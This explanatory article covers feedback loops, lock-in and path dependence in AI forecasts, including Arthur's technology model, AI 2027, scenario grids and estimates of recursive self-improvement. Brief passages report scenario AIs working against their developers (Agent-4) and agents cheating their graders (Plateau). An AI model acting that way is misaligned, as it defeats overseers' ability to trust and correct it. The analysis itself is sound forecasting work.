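# Positive feedback loops and path dependence in scenarios of AI development

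## What is a positive feedback loop, and when does it lock in a path?

A positive feedback loop, also called a reinforcing loop, is a circular chain of causes in which a change leads to more of the same change. Compound interest and bank runs are both examples, so "positive" here does not mean good. The opposite is a balancing loop, in which a change triggers effects that counteract it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns off the heating.

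Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) contain at least one reinforcing loop. Better AI systems help researchers build still better ones. A successful product brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power (compute) that trains and runs the next product. Users supply data, and a technical standard attracts adopters because people expect it to win.

Forecasters draw three easily confused conclusions from loops like these. The first is that growth causes more growth, so progress speeds up. The second is that a lead over rivals helps the leader extend it, so the gap widens. The third is lock-in, where the world reaches a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even for a better alternative. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

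### Stocks, flows and the strength of a loop

A savings account has all the parts of a loop. The balance is a stock, a quantity that builds up over time and the owner can check at any moment. Interest is a flow, which changes the stock at some rate per year. The balance earns interest, the interest adds to the balance, and the larger balance earns more. At 7% a year, 100 dollars becomes 200 in about ten years and 400 in about twenty. If the owner works fewer hours when the account is full and more when it runs low, that habit adds a balancing loop to the same stock. The balance then follows whichever loop is stronger at the time.

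Economists compare loops using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. A balance that is 1% larger earns 1% more interest, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Most relevant loops have several links. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the elasticities of the links to get the loop strength, which measures how much of a change returns after one round.

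The central loop has two links. More efficient algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%. The loop strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If either link falls to zero, the loop breaks, no matter how strong the other link is.

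The stock of known algorithms also affects the pace of discovery directly, because past finds can make the next ones easier or harder. This creates a shorter loop alongside the longer one. When several loops act on the same stock, their strengths add, so if the shorter loop has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7.

If that total is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises even if nobody adds people, chips or money from outside, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. For the savings account, the total is exactly 1. It would be above 1 if the bank paid higher rates on larger balances, and below 1 if the bank cut the rate as the balance grew. Even with a falling rate, the account would keep growing and earning interest on its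 interest.

A reinforcing loop does not necessarily accelerate growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output as new input. That adds 2 units, so input grows by 1%. If input and output both double, to 400 and 40, reinvestment rises to 4 units but growth is still 1%. Growth speeds up only if output more than doubles when input doubles. If 400 units of input yield 80 units of output, growth is 2%, and if 800 then yield 320, it is 4%. For growth to keep accelerating, each doubling of input must take less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as many units.

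Acceleration also doesn't last forever. As a system nears a physical limit, extra input yields less, and the total drops back below 1. Forethought therefore treats acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve. A forecaster who has shown that the total exceeds 1 today still has to estimate how long it will stay above 1.

Loose terms have confused much of this discussion. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that writers use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways: for any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for AI development that runs with full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree that recursive self-improvement has begun and disagree completely about what happens next.

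### When faster growth widens a lead

The threshold of 1 applies to one stock growing on its own, but a race involves two. In this example, two AI developers follow exactly the same path, with the second 12 months behind the first. The table shows the leader's first six doublings of capability, with time counted from the leader's start. In the first case, every doubling takes 12 months. In the other two, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes either 20% less or 20% more time than the one before. Growth is steady within each doubling.

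| Leader's doublings completed | Constant pace: month, lead | Accelerating: month, lead | Slowing: month, lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 2.0× | 12, 2.0× | 12, 2.0× |
| 2 | 24, 2.0× | 22, 2.3× | 26, 1.8× |
| 3 | 36, 2.0× | 29, 2.7× | 44, 1.6× |
| 4 | 48, 2.0× | 35, 3.4× | 64, 1.5× |
| 5 | 60, 2.0× | 40, 4.4× | 89, 1.4× |
| 6 | 72, 2.0× | 44, 5.7× | 119, 1.3× |

If capabilities grow at a constant rate, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. Both developers have a reinforcing loop, but it doesn't change the ratio between them. That ratio rises to nearly 6 by month 44 if growth accelerates, and falls to about 1.3 if growth slows.

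The follower stays 12 months behind in all three cases, but the capability gap that those 12 months represent changes. When the leader finishes its sixth doubling in the accelerating case, the follower is where the leader was at month 32, after about three and a half doublings. The accelerating case corresponds to a total loop strength of about 1.3, and the slowing case to about 0.7.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times (12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on) never add up to more than 60 months, so capability would have to become infinite by the end of year five. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. No real process can complete such a series, so the ratios in the table hold only until growth reaches some limit.

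The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. If instead each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the larger one grows faster. By the time the larger economy has doubled, the smaller one has grown by less than 7%, and the ratio has risen from 8 to 15.

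Both examples make the questionable assumption that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader to others, shortens the lag. To keep the lead at twofold in month 44 of the accelerating case, the follower would have to cut its lag from 12 months to just under 4. That would take a lot of copying, but the follower only has to reproduce methods the leader had to discover. Forethought considers several objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest and finds this one fairly convincing. Trade also matters, because countries that trade heavily grow more like one economy than like separate ones.

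Accelerating growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for rivals to diverge. The gap between them depends on the balance between the forces that widen it and the forces that close it. If the leader's extra revenue and data add 10% to the gap each year while copying removes 15%, the gap shrinks by about 5% a year. If the two figures are swapped, it grows by about 5% a year.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies around this balance. Sytsma uses the title phrase for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. In the model, self-improving AI is one route to such a lead, but there are also routes that don't require it. Wide deployment can generate data that improves the product, and earnings can pay for infrastructure that the follower cannot match.

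His definition requires that the gap widen and that the follower can no longer do anything about it. A lead can grow for years and still vanish if the follower doubles its spending or the leader makes a bad decision. For the gap to become permanent, something has to remove the forces that could reverse it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how that can happen.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

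Standard economic theory mostly deals with diminishing returns. In an example from the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams, and once power companies have used the best of them, each further unit of hydropower costs more. Hydropower and oil therefore end up sharing the market. Arthur asked what happens when each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, because users gain experience with it or engineers keep improving it.

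*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first they use both sides. Then, by chance, more drivers use one side, which gives others more reason to join them, and soon everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be better than the other. Once everyone drives on the same side, a small reward for using the other would not persuade anyone to switch.

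The model replaces drivers with buyers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them have a natural taste for A and half for B. Each compares the two payoffs on arrival, takes the better one and keeps it. A payoff has a fixed part, which reflects taste, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters. Let the taste difference be 2 and the gain 0.1 per earlier adopter:

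| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses the one they prefer. An adopter who prefers B chooses A instead once the benefit of A's popularity, 0.1 × (A's lead), exceeds the taste difference of 2. The critical lead is the taste difference divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 / 0.1 = 20. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs tie, and we assume that adopters then follow their own taste. Once A leads by 21, every new adopter chooses A, and each one extends the lead and makes A more attractive to the next. The same happens with B if B leads by 21.

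Before that point, each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one with equal odds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix that restates the model, describes the result as a random walk between two absorbing barriers. Once the lead reaches either barrier, it permanently stops moving at random. This is the gambler's ruin problem. With each barrier 21 steps from the start, the walk takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters to reach one, with a standard deviation of about 360.

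Chance alone determines which barrier is reached. From an even start, each technology wins half the time. A lead of 10 raises A's chance of winning to 31 in 42, or about 74%, so an early lead helps considerably even before it guarantees the outcome.

The moment of lock-in is also very hard to see from outside. If it comes after 441 adopters, the winner has 231 of them and the loser 210. Most observers would call that 52 to 48 split a close race, even though the outcome is already fixed. A thousand adopters later, the winner's share is 85%.

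In path dependence, the outcome depends on the order of earlier events. Suppose there are 42 adopters, of whom 21 prefer A and 21 prefer B. If those who prefer A all arrive first, A leads by 21 to nil, and the others then adopt A too. If the order is reversed, everyone adopts B. If the two groups alternate, the market splits 21 to 21. The people, the payoffs and the starting point of zero adopters are the same in each case, which is why Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, where a slightly different starting point leads to a different outcome.

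### What happens without increasing returns

If the gain per adopter is zero, the barriers disappear. Everyone always follows their own taste, so no lead, however large, changes anyone's decision. The lead still fluctuates, and after 10,000 adopters it will typically be around 100. That is nearly five times the lead that was enough for lock-in before, but here it means a market share of only 50.5%. As the market grows, the shares get closer to half and half, whatever order people arrived in. All three line-ups of the 42 adopters end 21 to 21.

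As the gain from each adopter shrinks, the barriers move outwards before disappearing. Halving the gain to 0.05 per adopter raises the lead needed for lock-in to 41 and makes the average wait almost four times as long, from 441 adopters to 1,681.

With diminishing returns, the loop becomes a balancing one. If each earlier adopter lowers the payoff by 0.1, then once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer A choose B, and the lead shrinks. The barriers now push the walk back towards the middle.

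### Lock-in, chance and inferior winners

Lock-in can also occur without chance. Arthur considers a market in which all adopters are alike. Suppose A's payoff is 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B's is 9 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 9. Each adoption then widens A's lead, so nobody ever chooses B. After 100 adopters, A's payoff is 20, but B's would have been 29 had the same people chosen it. Every adopter has chosen sensibly, but the market has locked into the worse technology. This happens without any path dependence, since anyone who knew the payoffs could have predicted it and the order in which identical adopters arrive makes no difference.

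*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that the path an economy locks into is "not necessarily efficient". A good technology can still win, so the model shows only that winning is poor evidence of quality where returns increase. Economists still dispute whether famous cases such as the QWERTY keyboard fit the model.

Lock-in becomes harder to reverse over time. When A leads by 21 adopters, an adopter who prefers B gains only 0.1 more from choosing A, so a subsidy to B of slightly more than 0.1 would win that person back. A thousand adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 100.1. In Arthur's account, this is why ordinary taxes and subsidies become ineffective in a locked-in market. It also means that a tiny intervention at the right moment could have kept A and B in competition.

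The technologies in Arthur's model have no owners, so nobody can give that push. Companies own most leading AI systems and set their prices, and a company that saw its rival's lead approach 21 would have good reason to offer a discount. The model's adopters also consider only past choices, whereas real buyers often guess at future ones. According to the 1989 article, such expectations can make lock-in more likely.

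Lock-in depends most on the assumption that returns never stop rising. Arthur points out that if the benefits of adoption level off, the two technologies can share the market. In the worked example, if each technology stops improving after its first 15 adopters, the advantage from popularity can never exceed 1.5. That is less than the taste difference of 2, so lock-in is impossible. If improvement stops after 30 adopters instead, lock-in can still happen, but only if one technology gets 21 ahead before the other has its tenth adopter. The chance of that is about 1 in 700, whereas lock-in was certain when returns kept rising.

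## How do AI scenarios use feedback loops?

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for readers to dispute it. The people who write it may think that future is likely, or may only want governments to prepare for it. Futures analysts have four main ways of building a feedback loop into a scenario.

Some scenario writers tell a story with specific dates, in which each generation of AI helps produce the next. Others turn the biggest uncertainties into yes-or-no questions and combine the answers into several futures, so that a feedback loop runs in some and stalls in others. In a causal-loop diagram, arrows run from causes to effects and eventually lead back to the start. A simulation uses equations instead of arrows to calculate what happens step by step. Economic models of AI research and RAND's model of two rival economies also use equations, and researchers have simulated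 a pause in AI development.

### AI 2027, a story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to December 2027. By then the company has built superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 bases its plot on one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. A value of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run. It excludes growth in compute, which AI 2027 credits with about half of all AI progress and which continues at its normal pace in the story. A tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore makes total progress 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to 5. The last column of the table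 shows the same calculation for the other stages.

| Date in the story | State of AI at OpenBrain | Speed of algorithmic progress | Implied speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists researchers | 1.5× | 1.25× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3× | 2× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4× | 2.5× |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10× | 5.5× |
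| August 2027 | AI dominates AI research | 25× | 13× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50× | 25.5× |

Each new system raises the multiplier, which brings the next system sooner. To predict when a milestone would be reached, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to get there from the previous one, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. At a multiplier of 10, for instance, four years of human work would take about five months.

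AI 2027 also limits the feedback loop. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments need compute and each extra coder adds less. Even so, this speed multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months while compute grows at its usual rate, so AI itself has to supply most of the acceleration. The scenario therefore assumes a loop strength above 1, as defined in the previous section, during those months.

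A second loop runs between countries, as each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry. China steals Agent-2, but by August it is two months behind, and its AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's speed, two months' work equals about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Then OpenBrain's own staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. Although the research loop sets the pace of events, the outcome depends on this decision by a few people. In one ending the race continues, and in the other OpenBrain slows down.

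A scenario with many details is unlikely to happen exactly as written. If it contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 11%. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland conceded that vivid specifics give critics more to attack and that any exact event probably won't happen.

### How the authors revised their dates

When *AI 2027* was published, its team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In July 2025 the team pushed its median for full coding automation back by another year and a half.

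Because AI 2027 gives dates for its events, its authors can grade its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. They later marked as a miss their prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026. They were closer on the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which they predicted would be about six months and was about seven.

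Most of the AI Futures Project's forecast dates now come from a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

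However, the model's forecast depended heavily on one parameter, which determines whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the model and warned that this one could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, where 1 means no effect. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the excess doubles every three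 and a half months, the date is November 2027. If current uplift is only 1.2 and the doubling time stays at five months, the date is May 2029.

In the same update, the AI Futures Project took into account that a better algorithm improves an AI system only after someone has trained a model with it. Adding that delay slowed the predicted takeoff.

The next revision went the other way. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, it had lagged well behind the story's other measures. All of these authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their dates depend on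 a feedback loop that nobody has yet measured precisely, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

### A grid of assumptions

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wanted to give policymakers several futures to compare. Its researchers listed 25 uncertainties, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win an AI race.

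*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios with two endings each, without assigning them probabilities. The researchers started with nine questions that each had two possible answers, giving 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. They discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, sorted the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of outside experts to produce the final five scenarios.

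| Scenario | Self-improvement of AI | Other main force | Starting growth of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Weak, because good data runs out | Disappointing products drive investors away | 2.5× a year |
| Big AI | Modest, because agents still need human oversight | Users supply data that improves the leaders' products | 3× a year |
| Diplomacy | Strong until governments intervene | Accidents and public alarm bring in controls | 3.25× a year |
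| Arms Race | Strong | Each country's progress makes the other hurry | 3.25× a year |
| Take-off | Strongest, because AI takes over its own development | Revenue and state support pay for more compute | 3.5× a year |

Plateau and Take-off show most clearly how an assumption determines whether a feedback loop operates. In both scenarios, developers train AI agents by trial and error and use software to grade the attempts. In Plateau, agents learn to cheat the graders, especially those built by other AI systems, and skills learned on one task don't carry over to others. In Take-off, AI systems can grade even loosely defined work such as writing, so each generation produces useful training material for the next. By mid-2026 in that scenario, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic development, although limited compute holds the overall speed-up to 1.5 times. A year later, research runs at three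 times its earlier pace.

In the Plateau scenario, agents cannot be trusted with long tasks, so they earn too little to keep investors interested. In Take-off, they earn enough to justify building the next data centre. Much of the difference between the two scenarios therefore depends on whether AI can reliably judge work done by AI.

The decision to discard some combinations also relies on assumptions. The researchers excluded every combination with an arms race but no automated AI research, because they thought governments would probably not make AI a national security priority otherwise. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also means that the rivalry loop can run only when the self-improvement loop does, a political claim that readers might well reject.

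A grid is an awkward tool for studying feedback because the factors in a loop depend on each other. The researchers chose nine factors that were as independent of each other as possible, and they left out rapid uptake of AI because they saw it as a consequence of other factors. But in Big AI, uptake is also a cause, since data from users helps three companies hold about 85% of the market.

The numbers in the scenarios illustrate the stories but can't be used to test them. The Centre used scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks, to show how far AI has automated research. It raised the scores by 0.2 to 0.25 points a year in the faster scenarios and 0.05 to 0.1 in the gradual ones, with exceptions for major events. It did not derive these increments from an equation for a feedback loop. Training compute also grows more than fivefold a year in the Take-off narrative,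 while the calculations start with 3.5-fold annual growth that then slows.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that AI development already contains feedback loops, since AI companies use their models to debug code and design experiments. It also cites a 12- to 15-fold annual gain in effective capability, from compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. But bigger budgets and more researchers could produce that gain without any help from AI.

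### Losing influence without a sudden jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could end up with very little influence even without an intelligence explosion or an AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI-made content increasingly shapes the culture in which citizens form their views. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in the others.

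Part of this argument would look like this in a causal-loop diagram:

AI's share of work →(+) AI companies' profits →(+) their political influence →(−) legal limits on AI →(−) AI's share of work

A plus sign means the two things change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. More influence means fewer limits, and fewer limits mean more work for AI. The two minus signs cancel out, so the loop is reinforcing.

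George Richardson, a specialist in system dynamics (the study of feedback through stocks and flows), warned in *Problems with Causal-Loop Diagrams* (1986) that these diagrams can mislead. When a plus sign links a flow to the stock it fills, the stock can keep growing even if the flow falls, contrary to the usual reading that both fall together. Suppose a town has 100 births and 50 deaths a year. If births drop to 80, the population still grows, by 30 a year instead of 50.

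A reader could easily make the same mistake with the loop above and expect a temporary tax on AI profits to reverse it. If political influence comes from money and contacts that companies have built up over years, it is a stock, so the tax or a bad year for profits would slow its growth without reducing it. The diagram also omits the strength and delay of each effect, so readers cannot tell from it whether the process takes five years or fifty, or whether an opposing loop would stop it.

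### Forces that push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like this one leave out opposing feedback loops. He found that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to social collapse, both use only feedback that makes the danger worse. He points to evidence that people resist, such as the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations of displaced workers.

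He also argues from path dependence. Early choices, such as whether developers release their models openly or what rules a government sets for chatbots, can have lasting effects on later systems. He compares this to Britain's railways, where an 1846 law settled a dispute over track width. Because the United States, China and the European Union start with very different institutions, he expects their paths to diverge, and he doubts that a single process will disempower people everywhere.

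A loop that a scenario leaves out may still be too weak to change the outcome, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that the loop they describe weakens resistance itself, since a strike hurts an employer only as long as the employer needs the strikers. The outcome may depend on whether people organise before they lose that leverage. Lock-in could then either protect early safeguards or make an early loss of influence permanent.

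In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that the slow pace of organisational change will also limit AI's progress. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and expect the full process to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to affect productivity because factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and work routines. If AI spreads in the same way, the revenue and data it generates will return to developers slowly, and the feedback loops that depend on them will stay weak.

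That argument applies less directly to the loop in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems for its own research, because an AI company can adopt its own product long before hospitals or law firms do. But such a company still depends partly on the outside world. In the Centre's Take-off scenario, developers run short of examples of real work and offer customers discounts in exchange for their data.

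### What would make a loop testable

Scenario writers first need to specify which quantity feeds back on itself, in units that someone can count. The progress multiplier meets this requirement in principle, because it compares weeks of research with AI to weeks without. "Human influence" has no such unit as it stands, but researchers could track the share of national income that goes to workers or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

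A scenario needs to state both the strength of a feedback loop and its delay. Suppose each new AI model makes research 20% faster. If a new model takes six months to build, research after two years is 1.2⁴ = 2.1 times as fast. If it takes a year, research is 1.2² = 1.4 times as fast. But research would also be 1.4 times as fast if each model took six months and made research just under 10% faster. Someone who observed that figure could not tell a slow loop from a weak one unless the scenario had specified both numbers in advance.

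A scenario that relies on a feedback loop should state how much progress the loop can produce before it reaches a limit. If ten years' worth of algorithmic progress remained at the normal pace, a loop running 50 times faster would use it up in about ten weeks. When a scenario states no limit, its author can explain away any slowdown by saying that the loop has reached it.

Finally, a scenario has to specify who benefits when a company improves its AI. In one ending of Plateau, a company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away some of its researchers, and a competitor matches it within four months. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps most of its gains and pulls ahead. Both scenarios begin with a company improving its AI, but they make opposite predictions about how long rivals will take to match each new leading model.

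## Do gains in AI capability speed up the next gains?

AI systems already improve the methods that produce AI systems. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, an example cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). This is a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which help produce better AI. For progress to accelerate by itself, each improvement must help research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large this effect must be and made a first estimate of its actual size.

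### The core loop, link by link

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Better algorithms alone cut the training compute needed to match it about 700-fold by 2026.

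In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The model adds training compute, which raises capability alongside algorithmic efficiency, and research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and compute for experiments. More capable AI increases research effort, which leads to new discoveries.

The shorter loop, in which past discoveries lead directly to new ones, has a strength well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each further percentage gain takes more work.

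Let s be the strength of this shorter loop. Let d be the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort, r the elasticity of effort with respect to capability, and c the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a total loop strength above 1, then reads

s + d × r × c > 1

Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives

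(d / (1 − s)) × r × c > 1

The fraction d / (1 − s) is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Economists can estimate it from historical data, because during steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The rearranged product differs from the total loop strength, but both pass 1 at the same moment. The first section's illustrative loops have a total strength of 0.7 and a rearranged product of 0.4 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.57.

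### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and experimental compute at the leading companies (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1).

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Across past models, one extra ECI point has corresponded to about 15% more efficiency or compute (1 / 6.5, where 6.5 is the elasticity of capability to efficiency).

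A 15% gain in efficiency brings one more ECI point, but when the return to research is 1, it also makes discoveries so much harder that research effort must rise by 15% to keep the growth rate constant. Growth speeds up if the extra point raises research effort by more than 15%, but if it raises effort by less, growth slows unless someone adds people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to keep growth constant without more people or chips.

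Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no net help at the start. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

The rearranged product is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. A loop of that strength would still speed up progress considerably, because each gain would lead to a further gain 56% as large, and so on. If outside inputs kept growing at a steady rate, efficiency would in the long run grow 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times as fast as it would from those inputs alone.

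Both percentages are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineering is also only one part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

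The threshold is just as sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, with estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year across all stages of development. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Estimated rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
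| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% |
| AI made engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| One of the two doublings in productivity came with the last 4 points | 15% | 17% |

Two of the four changes reverse the conclusion. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody can say how much this matters without knowing how much companies spend on each input. The estimate of 0.56 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

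### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Even a product above 1 might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that job's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 to 55. Cutting it by a factor of ten again reduces the total only to 50.5. Almost all the remaining compute goes to the job that AI can't improve, so overall efficiency can never quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A low ceiling has the same effect, because software that uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

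Spurts of progress are most likely where a computer can check each attempt using few resources. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turned language models' research ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the results to guide its search. On one post-training task (improving a model after its main training), the search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method.

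METR's experiments suggest how such a search stops yielding gains. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed contests. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and the returns to paying them fell much more slowly.

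Acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. The core loop depends on AI that is good at improving algorithms, but most of the economy needs other abilities, such as managing a building project. If efficiency starts growing twice as fast but each percentage gain does half as much for these broader abilities, they will improve no faster than before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. An extra ECI point may therefore add less to research than the calibration implies.

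It also matters whether better algorithms make AI cheaper or more able. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. Cheaper AI lets a company run more copies, and more able AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. If people still have to do tasks that take up 20% of a project's time, no number of AI copies can make the project more than five times as fast, even if their labour is free and instant. More able AI that halves the human share to 10% raises the limit to ten times.

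### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could take over parts of AI development besides software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives the paper's rough estimates. Effective compute means compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

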